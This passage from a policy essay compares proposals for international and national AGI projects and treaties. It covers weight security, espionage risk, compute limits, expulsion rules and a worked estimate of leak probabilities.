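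Dividing the weights does not protect research methods, which can be worth as much as a model and which engineers can remember and take to another job. The transformer, for example, is the design behind today's language models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in methods. A rival that learned of a comparable advance could save about two years without stealing any weights.

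### When the rival is inside

Belfield would keep China out of his partnership because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable. Other proposals would admit China. Their members would then be trying to stop everyone, including one another, from developing the technology outside the agreed limits, rather than keep it from one rival.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China could lead the effort, and every country could join. Members would ban training runs above a certain size everywhere else (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP) and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. They would also deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

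The facility would have no connection to the internet. Researchers would see only the information they needed, undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. They could not work on similar projects after leaving.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may weaken security. They would therefore open the ban to many countries but restrict the most advanced research to a few people. Even researchers from member countries would receive results only after a review. This would limit leaks, but most governments would give up their own projects for one whose most important work they could not see.

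The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets, since it remained secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it was secret only from the public, not from the Soviet Union, which had two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

The choice of site could also cause disputes. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. But the United States now lists Singapore as a high-risk country for chip diversion. They also describe a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single site. This would allow more varied research but leave more sites to guard.

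Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty rather than a joint project. They fear that superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it until there was a safe way to do so.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models at a scale developers have already reached. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

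Including China would close the largest gap in a ban by Western states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore still need export controls against outsiders, but China would help enforce them instead of being their target. It could also stop its own companies from selling chips to outsiders.

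The treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, and inspections might reveal sensitive information to a rival. Scher and colleagues accept both drawbacks. They also acknowledge that a country that abandoned the treaty could move quickly, because its data centres would still exist.

Chip limits alone would soon become too loose. In recent years, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to 0.6 of a chip after three years to give the same protection. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a small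 group can do this research without a large building or an unusual amount of electricity, so violations would be harder to find than hidden data centres.

Scher and colleagues take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties, as one of the models for their proposed treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after joining and then leaving. The NPT can still be useful despite these four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think their own treaty would fail with even one.

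### Default rules, custody and expulsion

The proposals differ most in what happens when members disagree and in what a member would keep if it left.

| Proposal | Who can join | If members cannot agree | Who holds the model | If a member breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | The United States decides | An American site, and possibly licensed organisations in other member countries | No set procedure, but the United States could end remote access |
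| Forethought | Nine founders, then any willing country | Weights stay locked, but willing applicants can join | Nine founders hold encrypted shares; data centres need usable weights to run the model | Penalties need a two-thirds vote; no separate procedure for expulsion |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | All countries, possibly led by the United States and China | The ban on outside training remains | One isolated facility, or fewer than ten laboratories | Loss of access to chips and chipmaking equipment |
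| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The training limits remain | No joint model | Pressure such as sanctions, then action to disrupt forbidden work |

Expulsion works best if members can use the technology but do not have a copy. Belfield's partnership could close a former member's account within hours, much as Anthropic shut off Fable 5. If it had already sent that member the weights, expulsion would stop only future deliveries. An expelled founder of Forethought's project would keep an encrypted share that was useless by itself, but it might have some of the project's data centres on its territory, with thousands of advanced chips.

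Some members would be dangerous to expel. The Netherlands and Japan would still make chipmaking machines after being expelled, and could sell them to the rival. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, an expelled country might no longer have to admit inspectors, so imposing sanctions on a country while keeping it as a member could be safer than expelling it.

### One country or several

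In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government could run such a project, without taking a position on whether it should. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or stop the training of new models. A separate division would track rivals' progress and plan for emergencies, including the theft of model weights.

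A national project has clear advantages for withholding the technology. One government would check all the staff, decide how many copies existed and respond to a leak without consulting anyone. It would not have to give partners access in return for their money. Belfield's security ranking supports this case, although he prefers the allied partnership overall.

Some of the advantage may come from having one project instead of several, whichever governments run it. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a single Western project would have fewer security systems to defend than several competing projects, and more money and government help to defend them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could even have more staff and buildings to protect than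 the projects it replaced.

The authors are unsure whether merging the projects would make theft more or less likely overall. They expect a merger to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. They lean against a merger, but mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one organisation.

Supporters of an international project also argue that a national one could push excluded allies into building their own. Belfield describes how the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and others could combine their machines, researchers and electricity without the United States. He considers this a second-best option and doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. But the threat of a separate project might be credible enough to win the allies a place in an American one.

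A joint project can be safer than a national one if the excluded allies would otherwise build their own model. Suppose a national project has a 5 per cent annual risk of its model leaking, while a joint project at a single site has a 7 per cent risk because it employs people from more countries. Over three years, the chance of a leak is 14 per cent for the national project and 20 per cent for the joint one. If the excluded allies build an equivalent model with the same 5 per cent risk, the chance that at least one of the two models leaks rises to 26 per cent. The national project is therefore safer only if the probability that the allies build their own model is below about 43 per cent.

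That probability is likely well below 43 per cent today, since the allies have little of the computing capacity needed for frontier models. It could rise if Washington cut off its allies again, as it did in June 2026, or if training became cheaper.

The calculation covers only theft, but a government can also release a technology deliberately, as the US did when it approved sales of H200 chips to China. If an AI project were purely national, allies could not stop the government from doing the same with a model. Under Forethought's proposal, the founding countries could block such a release if the final treaty required their consent.
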